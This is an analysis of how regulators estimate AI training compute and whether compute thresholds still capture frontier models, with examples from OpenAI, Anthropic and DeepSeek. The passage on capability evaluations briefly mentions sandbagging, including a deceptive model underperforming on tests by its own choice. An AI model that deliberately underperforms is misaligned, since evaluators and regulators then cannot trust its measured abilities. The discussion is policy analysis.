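Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that GPT-4.5 "very likely" used more training compute than GPT-5. Every earlier GPT model had used more than the one before it. The comparison covers each model's final training run, including post-training, but excludes experiments. With experiments included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

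According to Epoch AI, most developers until 2024 used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Researchers then developed the techniques behind reasoning models. With these techniques, tripling the small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the large pre-training budget. Epoch AI roughly estimates that with them a developer could cut pre-training compute tenfold and get the same performance. In its example, a model like GPT-4.5 costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, and the new techniques reduce the pre-training cost to $20 million.

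OpenAI could instead have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the post-training data. Anthropic's models were ahead at coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023.

This is an argument about what a company in OpenAI's position would sensibly do, and it could be wrong if OpenAI had made more progress with post-training than outsiders knew. But OpenAI has since published data that support it. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, written by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in November 2026, gives the pre-training loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, and that GPT-5.5 was about level with GPT-4.5. Algorithms improved between 2023 and 2025, so a later model with the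 same loss as GPT-4 probably didn't have a much larger pre-training run.

The loss data has some limitations. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The change should not affect the comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, since it came before both. OpenAI also measured loss on a small sample of text, and pre-training loss doesn't reflect the compute used in post-training.

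### GPT-5 and the two thresholds

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 below 10^26. If that estimate is accurate to within a factor of 3, in the sense used in Epoch AI's confidence labels, there is about a 25% chance that GPT-4.5 exceeded 10^26 and a smaller chance that GPT-5 did.

Epoch AI's cost figures make this less certain. At $13 million for 10^25 operations, the $200 million in its example would buy more than 1.5 × 10^26, over twice the compute Epoch AI lists for GPT-4.5. A footnote to the same article suggests that GPT-4.5 cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which cost about $500 million. The $200 million is only illustrative, and OpenAI may have paid more for its chips than this rate assumes. Still, GPT-4.5 could have been much closer to the American threshold than the database suggests.

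GPT-5 very likely exceeded the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If OpenAI built it on GPT-4o or a model of similar size, pre-training alone took several times that much. A model that only matched GPT-4.5 might have stayed below the threshold, since a tenfold cut in GPT-4.5's pre-training compute would bring its total to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP, but GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 at many tasks. On these estimates, GPT-5 falls under the AI Act's presumption of systemic risk but is not a frontier model under California's SB 53.

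Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, because the saving from post-training could not last. It cites an estimate that post-training compute can grow tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that starts at 1% of pre-training compute would match it after eight months, and any further increase would be expensive. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models without publishing their training compute. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761, against 0.876 for GPT-4.5, but either more compute or better algorithms could explain the improvement.

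### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on X that people tend to overestimate the compute needed to train its models. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of capabilities, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). His colleague Jared Kaplan repeated the claim in an article the same day, as Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*.

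The published accounts do not give a figure for any individual model or explain how the compute was counted. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that McCandlish later confirmed that the totals include post-training. It remains unclear whether they also include the compute used to generate synthetic data, which the European Commission counts if the data are not public.

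Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly verified the claim. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, was in the best position to do so. Anthropic gave it about 11 weeks of internal data for a study of how fast the company's research was accelerating (Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). The data included training compute, according to a German version of METR's summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The site is a weak source, but this detail is consistent with the access Anthropic described. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR's report came out a month before McCandlish's claim.

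Anthropic's claim that most of its 2026 Claude models were trained with less than 10^26 FLOPs is probably true. The company was preparing to go public that autumn, which gave it a reason to appear efficient but also a strong reason not to make false statements about its business. The claim also supports Anthropic's case for a legal threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, but McCandlish expects that lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

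Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stops in mid-2025, so it has no estimates for the 2026 models to compare with the claim. Its closest estimate is for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Epoch AI put that model's training compute at 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, within a likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26, partly because the model was larger than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and might have been comparable to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Either that estimate is too high, or Anthropic went on to train better models with less compute.

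One outside analyst has already lowered his estimate. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov explains that he had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Opus 4 series, assuming a cluster of about 50,000 H100 chips that used an 8-bit number format. He now thinks it more likely that Anthropic used 25,000 chips and a 16-bit format, which runs at half the speed. Halving both reduces the estimate to a quarter:

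3 × 10^26 ÷ 4 = 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Neither the number of chips nor the format is public, and together they decide which side of the American threshold the series is on.

McCandlish said "most," so some models may exceed 10^26. Nesov thinks Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's largest models, may be among them, and probably Opus 5.5. One such model would make Anthropic a frontier developer under SB 53, but most of its new models would still not need a transparency report.

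IT之家 also reports that McCandlish said the Hugging Face incident fell outside regulation because the rules rely on the 10^26 threshold. SB 53's injury requirement is still the better explanation, because the agents in that attack belonged to OpenAI and McCandlish acknowledges that he has no access to other developers' training data. If he is right about the compute, though, removing the injury requirement alone would not have made the attack reportable.

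### Why test scores give the wrong compute

Kaplan attributes the low figures to better algorithms. He argues that these have driven so much recent progress that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations in a single training run, though he adds that compute remains vital for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. If he is right about algorithms, it becomes much harder to infer a model's training compute from its test scores.

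Epoch AI's method assumes that a model with a given score used about as much compute as other models with that score. A developer with better algorithms or data needs less, so the estimate comes out too high. A less efficient developer needs more, and the estimate comes out too low. In this invented example, the reference models are the ones whose compute is known:

| Efficiency compared with the reference models | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores (FLOP) | Result at a threshold of 10^26 |
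|---|---|---|---|
| Three times as efficient | 5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Wrongly counted as above |
| The same | 1.5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Correctly counted as above |
| Half as efficient | 1.4 × 10^26 | 7 × 10^25 | Wrongly counted as below |

Epoch AI's own tests show errors in both directions. The method gave 4.6 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-V2, which actually took 1.0 × 10^24. It gave 2.6 × 10^25 for Llama 3.1 405B, which is about a third too low. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors. If he is right, estimates for Claude models will usually be too high, and the error will grow if Anthropic becomes even more efficient relative to its competitors.

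Staff could correct for a developer's efficiency if they knew it, but measuring it requires the compute figure they are trying to estimate. The average error of 2.2-fold that Epoch AI found doesn't solve this problem, because it comes from models with known compute, and developers that keep their compute secret may differ from those that publish it.

Reinforcement learning makes scores an even less reliable guide to training compute. On Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's GPT-4o scores 127, o1 142.5 and o3 149, although their pre-training losses are almost identical. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than any of them but scores only 137. Judging compute by score would therefore put o3 well above GPT-4.5. Epoch AI avoids this mistake by not applying its method to reasoning models. But most leading models are now reasoning models, so the method can no longer be used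 for the models regulators most want to know about.

### Models that stay inside the company

Kaplan's article also revealed three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored 186.3 on the internal index, while Anthropic's best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. OpenAI's chart also includes an unreleased November model, with a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra. A public inventory could not have listed these models before the companies disclosed them, and still can't list their compute.

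The most capable model in a database may therefore be months behind the most capable one in use, which also distorts trends. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Thezvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who found that the recent acceleration in AI progress is visible only when internal models are included. Developers use internal models for their own research, so these models can matter to a regulator even if customers never get access to them.

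Epoch AI gives itself two weeks from a major model's release to list it, but Anthropic's August model had existed for at least three months before the public learned of it. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Nesov guesses that this run will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, three times as many as the largest known run. If he is right, a frontier-relative threshold based on public data would be three times too low from the end of that run until someone outside Anthropic learned of it.

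### Several products from one base model

The loss figures also suggest that inventories count some base models more than once. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have separate entries in Epoch AI's list, but their losses are 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902, about what one would expect if OpenAI had built all three on the same base model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet also have separate entries, and both have a loss of 0.279. Separate training runs could produce the same loss, so this isn't proof. But if o1 and o3 share GPT-4o's base model and the two Claude models share another, Epoch AI's count of 33 models above 10^25 falls to 30 under its own rule.

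Developers can also resume pre-training after releasing a model. Nesov suspects that Fable 5.2 is the original Fable 5 with more training, and that Opus 5 was an early version of Opus 5.5. If a company releases a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations and then trains it with 3 × 10^25 more, the second product's total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the American threshold. An outsider who treats the second product as a new model, or as a minor update, will get the total wrong.

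A company can also train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Nesov thinks Opus 4.8 may have been trained partly on outputs from Mythos 5. The European Commission doesn't count the larger model's training compute toward the smaller model's total, and Epoch AI considers it an open question whether to do so. A low figure for a Claude model may therefore be correct but leave out compute that was needed to develop its capabilities.

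Open-weight models pose the opposite problem, because people upload so many fine-tuned, merged and compressed versions to sites such as Hugging Face that no staff could examine them all. Epoch AI's rule against counting such versions keeps its list usable, but the list may miss the rare modification that makes a model much more dangerous, particularly one that used little compute.

### The case for secrecy

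Developers have good reasons to keep compute figures confidential. Competitors can combine a model's training compute with its test scores to see how efficient its developer is and how much they themselves could still gain. When Pachocki published OpenAI's losses, he acknowledged that competitors would see the company's position more clearly. McCandlish also conceded that disclosing the compute range was a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important to keep the range secret.

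There is also a safety argument for secrecy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report, arguing that revealing what drives the company's progress could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is stronger for training methods than for a single compute total, although a government or small company could still use the total to estimate how large a cluster it would need.

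### How regulators could get the missing figures

Regulators could estimate training compute from the capacity of a company's data centres, but this gives only an upper limit. Suppose the roughly 500,000 chips that Josh You attributed to OpenAI in early 2025 were all H100s and spent 90 days on one run at 40% utilisation:

500,000 × 989 trillion × 0.40 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP

That is about 24 times the estimate for GPT-4.5. A real run would get far fewer chips. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments. Capacity figures can help rule out that a small developer trained a model above a threshold, but they are nearly useless for checking OpenAI.

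If Anthropic's figures are right, monitoring large clusters is also a weaker safeguard. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 H100s could perform 7.5 × 10^25 operations in about three months. Biden's executive order required owners to report only clusters of about 101,000 or more such chips. BackslashN worries that international agreements based on monitoring compute would therefore miss dangerous projects. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous capabilities require. He guesses that matching the original Fable 5 would take about 10^26 operations even with the latest improvements in training.

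Cloud companies have more precise records, because they bill customers for chip time. Suppose a developer used 100 million H100-hours in a quarter. At 40% utilisation that is 1.4 × 10^26 operations, enough for a model above the American threshold. But if only a fifth went to the final training run, that run used 2.8 × 10^25 operations. The provider may not know how the customer divided the time, and the customer may also use other providers or its own data centres. The records are best for checking a figure the developer has declared, since it can't have used more chip-hours than its rented and owned chips could supply.

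Investors sometimes obtain information that regulators lack. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an analysis that drew new evidence on research compute from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Such evidence covers a company's total spending, so it can narrow an estimate but is unlikely to settle whether a particular model exceeds a compute threshold.

Pachocki proposes that developers instead compare pre-training loss and set a common limit on it. Faisal notes that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the published numbers can't be ranked across companies. Kaplan objects that a developer could easily make its loss look worse, for example by changing how it ends the pre-training run, and still get an equally good model after reinforcement learning. A compute total is harder to manipulate because chip use and billing leave records.

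The most reliable remedy is compulsory, confidential reporting of each model's training compute. The EU already requires this above 10^25 FLOP, but SB 53 doesn't. A report should separate pre-training, post-training and synthetic data, since laws count these differently, and should name the base model so officials can tell a new model from an updated one. Developers should report internal models too. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to give independent evaluators access similar to that of their own staff, and those evaluators could check the declared totals against training records.

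The regulator could then publish a range for each model, such as 10^25 to 10^26, and keep the exact figure secret. A range would be enough to correct most errors in a public database. Competitors would still learn something from it, but Anthropic has already accepted a similar drawback by disclosing that most of its 2026 models are below 10^26.

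## DeepSeek and reasoning models: strong capabilities below the threshold

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, an open-weight model, along with the figures needed to calculate its training compute, which is about a third of the European threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which Epoch AI lists above the threshold. Even knowing V3's compute almost exactly, a regulator would have had to treat the model as exempt unless the European Commission used its power to designate models below the threshold.

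### The DeepSeek-V3 calculation

V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token. DeepSeek (2024) reports that it pre-trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Someone who used all 671 billion parameters by mistake would get 6.0 × 10^25 and place the model well above the threshold.

The hardware figures support the lower number. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for export to China. Performing 3.3 × 10^24 operations in that time would require 35% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, which is an ordinary rate. All training stages took 2.788 million chip-hours in total. To perform 10^25 operations in that time, the chips would have had to run constantly at their full 16-bit speed, or at half their full speed in the 8-bit format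 that DeepSeek used for part of the work.

Under the EU's rules, DeepSeek would also have to count the compute it used to generate any unpublished training text with another model. If that model also had 37 billion active parameters, it would have had to generate about 90 trillion tokens, six times V3's pre-training data, to bring the total to 10^25 FLOP. V3 was therefore below the threshold on any plausible count.

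One American rule does cover models of this size. *Beyond FLOPs*, by Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, describes a Treasury rule on investment in Chinese technology companies, in force since January 2025. It prohibits certain transactions involving AI systems trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and requires investors to report certain others involving systems above 10^23.

In DeepSeek's test results, V3 outperformed every other open-weight model, including Llama 3.1 405B. It beat the leading closed models on competitive programming problems, was slightly behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet on software engineering, and scored lower than both Claude and GPT-4o on English factual knowledge. DeepSeek reported these results about its own model, and they measure general ability, not danger. Even so, Llama 3.1 405B took nearly twelve times as much compute to train, and that model's compute figure is not in doubt.

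Newer open-weight models with a similar design can stay below the threshold for a long time. A developer could pre-train a model with 37 billion active parameters on 45 trillion tokens, three times as many as DeepSeek used, before reaching 10^25 FLOP.

Capability can outgrow pre-training compute in four main ways, and the rules for counting compute deal with them unevenly:

| Source of capability | EU count | California's count |
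|---|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Nothing to count | Nothing to count |
| Reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Distillation | The student's training and the generation of unpublished training text, but not the teacher's training | The student's training |
| Inference compute spent on users' requests | Not counted | Not counted |

### Better algorithms

Epoch AI cites estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold a year. At the slowest rate, a developer would have to wait almost two years to match a 10^25 FLOP model with the compute that DeepSeek used for V3. At the fastest, the wait would be eight months. An official who reviews a threshold once a year can't tell from these figures whether the review is early or late.

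A single developer can also move much faster than the average. V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B. At the average rate, the compute needed would have fallen by a factor of 1.3 to 2 in that time, far less than the twelvefold difference between the two models. Nearly all of that difference comes from the active parameters, since the two models were trained on similar amounts of data. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, while V3 uses a small fraction of its own. The comparison slightly overstates V3's gain, because Epoch AI's estimate of Llama's compute from its test scores was lower than the actual figure, at 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP, which suggests that Llama was less efficient than its peers. V3 still used only about an eighth of that estimate.

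Other designs may reduce training compute further. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind architecture that performed about as well as standard models trained on more than six times as many tokens.

A rule that counts operations can't capture this kind of progress, because the operations saved never take place. One proposal is to measure "effective compute", the amount a model would have needed without the algorithmic improvements. If V3 is as good as Llama 3.1 405B, its effective compute relative to Llama is 3.8 × 10^25 operations, well above the European threshold. But this figure depends on which test is used to compare the models, and nobody knows it until the model is trained. Heim and Koessler consider the measure promising but advise regulators not to use it yet.

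Thresholds might themselves encourage developers to use less compute. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a post in Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, makes this argument but notes that small firms and Chinese companies facing export controls already have strong reasons to save compute. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn worry that developers will stop training at the threshold and release worse models than they could have. V3 is poor evidence of that, since a company trying to avoid the European rules had no reason to stop at a third of the limit. If avoidance became common, a model database should show a cluster of models just below 10^25, although estimates accurate only to within a factor of 3 would blur it.

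### Reinforcement learning after pre-training

Post-training V3 took 5,000 chip-hours, less than 0.2% of the total used to train the model. DeepSeek then produced R1 by training V3 with much more reinforcement learning. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, describes R1's reasoning as on par with that of OpenAI's o1.

Both the EU and California count reinforcement learning, but they give an operation the same weight at every stage of training. DeepSeek could have used twice as much compute on reinforcement learning as on pre-training before reaching 10^25 FLOP. Heim and Koessler cite research suggesting that post-training improvements can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. For a model of V3's size, that is equivalent to between 1.6 × 10^25 and 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP. They would still leave post-training out of the count, and suggest that regulators could instead allow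 for it by setting the threshold about ten times lower as a safety buffer. A European threshold of 10^24 would have covered V3.

Counting every bit of post-training has a practical drawback. By the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama models, according to Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*. They propose that the United States count fine-tuning only if it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. To be confident that a model has really improved, they want its loss to fall by 2%, about twice the usual random variation. The compute then has to grow by a factor of:

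0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

Pistillo and Villalobos round the 14.4% increase up to 15%. Their derivation is sound for more training of the same kind, but the scaling law describes pre-training, and reinforcement learning can achieve far more with the same compute. A 15% rule would not cover a fine-tuning method they mention, which greatly improved performance with 1% or less of the pre-training compute.

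An inclusive count of training compute will work better if reinforcement learning keeps growing. Once reinforcement learning takes as much compute as pre-training, leaving it out would halve a model's total.

### Distillation

DeepSeek also used distillation. During post-training, it transferred reasoning skills to V3 from a model in the R1 series. It released R1 a month after V3, so a database arranged by release date would list V3 before the series used to train it.

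Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation reduces the compute needed by up to tenfold. That estimate relies partly on students being about ten times smaller than their teachers, which isn't the same as needing ten times less compute for equal ability. In the experiment they plot, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute. They also describe how a company could deliberately avoid the law by training a teacher above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling only a student below the threshold.

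Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* argues that this is unlikely to work in Europe, because the AI Act also lets regulators classify a model by benchmarks and other technical tools. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that a company uses only internally can in some cases count as being on the market, so the hidden teacher might be covered too.

Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two remedies. A law could cover every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, or it could set a threshold ten times lower for distilled models. If V3's teacher was built on a base model of V3's size, the teacher was probably below 10^25 as well, and the first remedy would not cover V3. The second would cover it by lowering the European threshold to 10^24.

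Either remedy requires an inventory that records which models were used to train which others. New York's original law covered models trained using frontier models, but the state has since dropped that rule. Such a record would be hard to complete from public information because developers can collect a competitor's outputs through its public service without telling anyone.

Pistillo and Villalobos discuss a related technique, model expansion, in which a developer adds untrained parameters to a finished model and continues training. It saves 20% to 76% of the compute. The EU would count both rounds of training, but a company whose total stayed below 10^25 FLOP would still benefit.

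### Inference compute

Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more inference compute, the computation spent when someone uses a trained model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that this could break the whole approach of regulating by training compute. He offers a rule of thumb, in which each order of magnitude is a factor of ten:

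effective orders of magnitude = those of pre-training + 0.7 × those of extra inference

A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute would perform like one trained with about 10^27, since 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. By the same rule, V3 would need only about five times its normal inference compute to perform like a model trained with 10^25 FLOP, and about 130 times to perform like one trained with 10^26.

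Ord acknowledges that the rule has limits. Extra inference helps most with mathematics, programming and other tasks whose answers can be checked, and many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that for most tasks, using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, and that going further adds little. But the plateaus have been rising. OpenAI showed that its o3 model was still improving when it used 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

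Inference is also expensive for whoever runs the model. Pistillo and Villalobos think this might discourage developers from using it to avoid a threshold. Ord adds that the expense makes downloaded or stolen weights less valuable, because whoever has them must still pay for every answer. This cost gives some protection against widespread misuse, but much less against someone who needs one difficult answer and can afford it.

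Pistillo and Villalobos would convert the extra inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and add it to the total. Ord objects that the law would then depend partly on how people use a model. If a thousand customers run V3 with different settings, a database can't list a single legal status for it. The total inference compute across all users wouldn't help either, since it mostly reflects the model's popularity.

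Ord's own suggestion is more practical. The law could keep a high threshold for ordinary models and add a lower one, such as 10^24, for models whose post-training lets them use a lot of inference. This would cover R1. An inventory would need another field recording whether the developer had trained the model to reason at length, and some models would be hard to classify.

A developer can also use inference during training, by having a reasoning model write proofs or programs, keeping the correct ones and training the next model on them. The EU counts this inference toward its training-compute threshold if the resulting data are not public, but does not count the same computation when it is performed for a customer.

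### Is compute still a useful filter?

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She also thinks policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at a given scale. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her conclusion that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

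Heim and Koessler reply that she misunderstands what the thresholds are for, since compute only has to serve as a first filter. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual, and doubted that post-training would let a model "leapfrog" others pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute.

The evidence on DeepSeek mostly supports Hooker on the threshold numbers. In 2024, Heim and Koessler classed models between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP as below the frontier and said that regulating them would be very cautious. A few months later, DeepSeek-V3, which falls in that range, matched several models above it. Heim and Koessler's claim about leapfrogging has held up better, because V3 made up for roughly one order of magnitude of compute and needed both a new design and post-training to do it.

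The harm from missing a model like V3 depends on what regulators already know about larger models. GPT-4o had been available for seven months when V3 appeared. If regulators had tested GPT-4o and found nothing dangerous, they would have lost little by overlooking V3, which had similar abilities. But if they had found a dangerous skill, exempting V3 would have been a serious problem, because anyone could download it and remove its safeguards.

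Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* defends thresholds by arguing that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute, so new dangers should appear in them first. That was a good argument when GPT-4 was the leading model, but it is weaker now. GPT-5 has outperformed GPT-4.5 with less training compute, and some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 used less than 10^26. A threshold of 10^26 can therefore miss models at the frontier, which is worse than missing models six months behind it.

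Regulators still have reason to use compute, because no other measure of a model's likely ability is as easy to establish before training. The two sides also disagree less than they appear to. *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy paper from Cohere, where Hooker led a research group, recommends thresholds that change over time, clearer rules for counting operations and additional ways of selecting models. Heim and Koessler accept all three in some form. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), which Koessler co-wrote, adds that a compute threshold should never determine whether a risky activity may go ahead.

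### Capability evaluations

A law could instead cover any model that performs as well as those already considered risky. A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 took this approach, according to Pistillo and Villalobos. It covered any model that developers could reasonably expect to perform as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The rule would still have applied as better algorithms reduced the compute needed for that performance. But no known model had used that much compute in 2024, so there was no score to compare with, and the final bill replaced the clause with a fixed compute threshold.

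An inventory for such a rule would have to list test results for each version of a model, along with who ran the tests, which tools the model had and how much inference compute it could use. If the inventory left out inference compute, a regulator might clear a reasoning model after testing it on a low setting, while a customer ran it on a much higher one.

Developers can manipulate evaluations more easily than compute totals. They can choose favourable tests or train a model to do badly on a known test while keeping the skill it measures. Heim and Koessler also mention "sandbagging", in which a developer deliberately makes a model underperform, or a deceptive model does so on its own. Even a test run in good faith can't prove that a model lacks a skill, because a different prompt may bring it out.

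Supporters of capability tests can answer that independent evaluators should choose the tests, keep them secret, and fine-tune the model first to draw out its full ability. This is persuasive for a handful of models, but it takes too much work to do for every release, so regulators need a quicker way to choose which models to test. Timing also matters when a model's weights are open, because a test after release would have shown how capable V3 was, but nobody could have recalled the copies people had already downloaded.

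### Number of users

Heim and Koessler suggest combining compute with the number of users, so that a rule also covers the most widely used models. More users mean more accidents and more chances of misuse. The AI Act already lists users and reach among the criteria for designating a model, and China requires filing for services offered to the public.

The inventory would need current user numbers for each country, which only the companies have. Heim and Koessler rate this measure as hard to circumvent, which seems too optimistic because a developer could sell access through resellers, or divide its customers among several brands and report each separately. A developer that releases open weights might not know the number itself. DeepSeek can count the accounts on its own app but not the people who run R1 on their own machines or through another company. A regulator could reduce the problem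 by making large hosting companies report too and by adding up the users of all products based on one model.

A user threshold would probably have covered R1 soon after its release, given the worldwide attention it received. Such a threshold would never cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, or one that a small group downloads for an attack. Heim and Koessler concede that user numbers are a poor guide to risks that arise before release, such as theft of the weights, and recommend them only as a supplement to compute.

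### Research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating companies according to their research spending. Anthropic's framework and the FRONTIER Act already combine a spending test with a compute threshold. A test based on spending alone would avoid the four counting problems, because a laboratory's budget includes experiments, reinforcement learning and the training of teacher models, whichever model they contribute to. It would also cover unreleased models.

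To apply a spending test, the regulator would need a list of companies with their audited research budgets and ownership. Epoch AI's database could help the regulator decide which developers to ask, but it couldn't supply their accounts. A company could try to stay below the threshold by booking research as product development, using a parent company's chips without paying for them, or moving work to a partner. California's revenue test includes affiliates to deal with a similar problem. A spending test could do the same, and could value borrowed chips at market prices.

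Frugal developers are a harder problem for a spending test. DeepSeek puts the cost of V3's official training at $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments. Even if all its research that year had cost 50 times as much, the total would have been about $280 million, far below a $1 billion threshold. Supporters of a spending test can reply that such companies usually follow the largest laboratories, where regulators would already have seen the same capabilities. V3 fits that pattern, since it matched models already on sale. But if a frugal company took the lead, a spending test would miss it, and officials would need a list of models with their test scores to notice.
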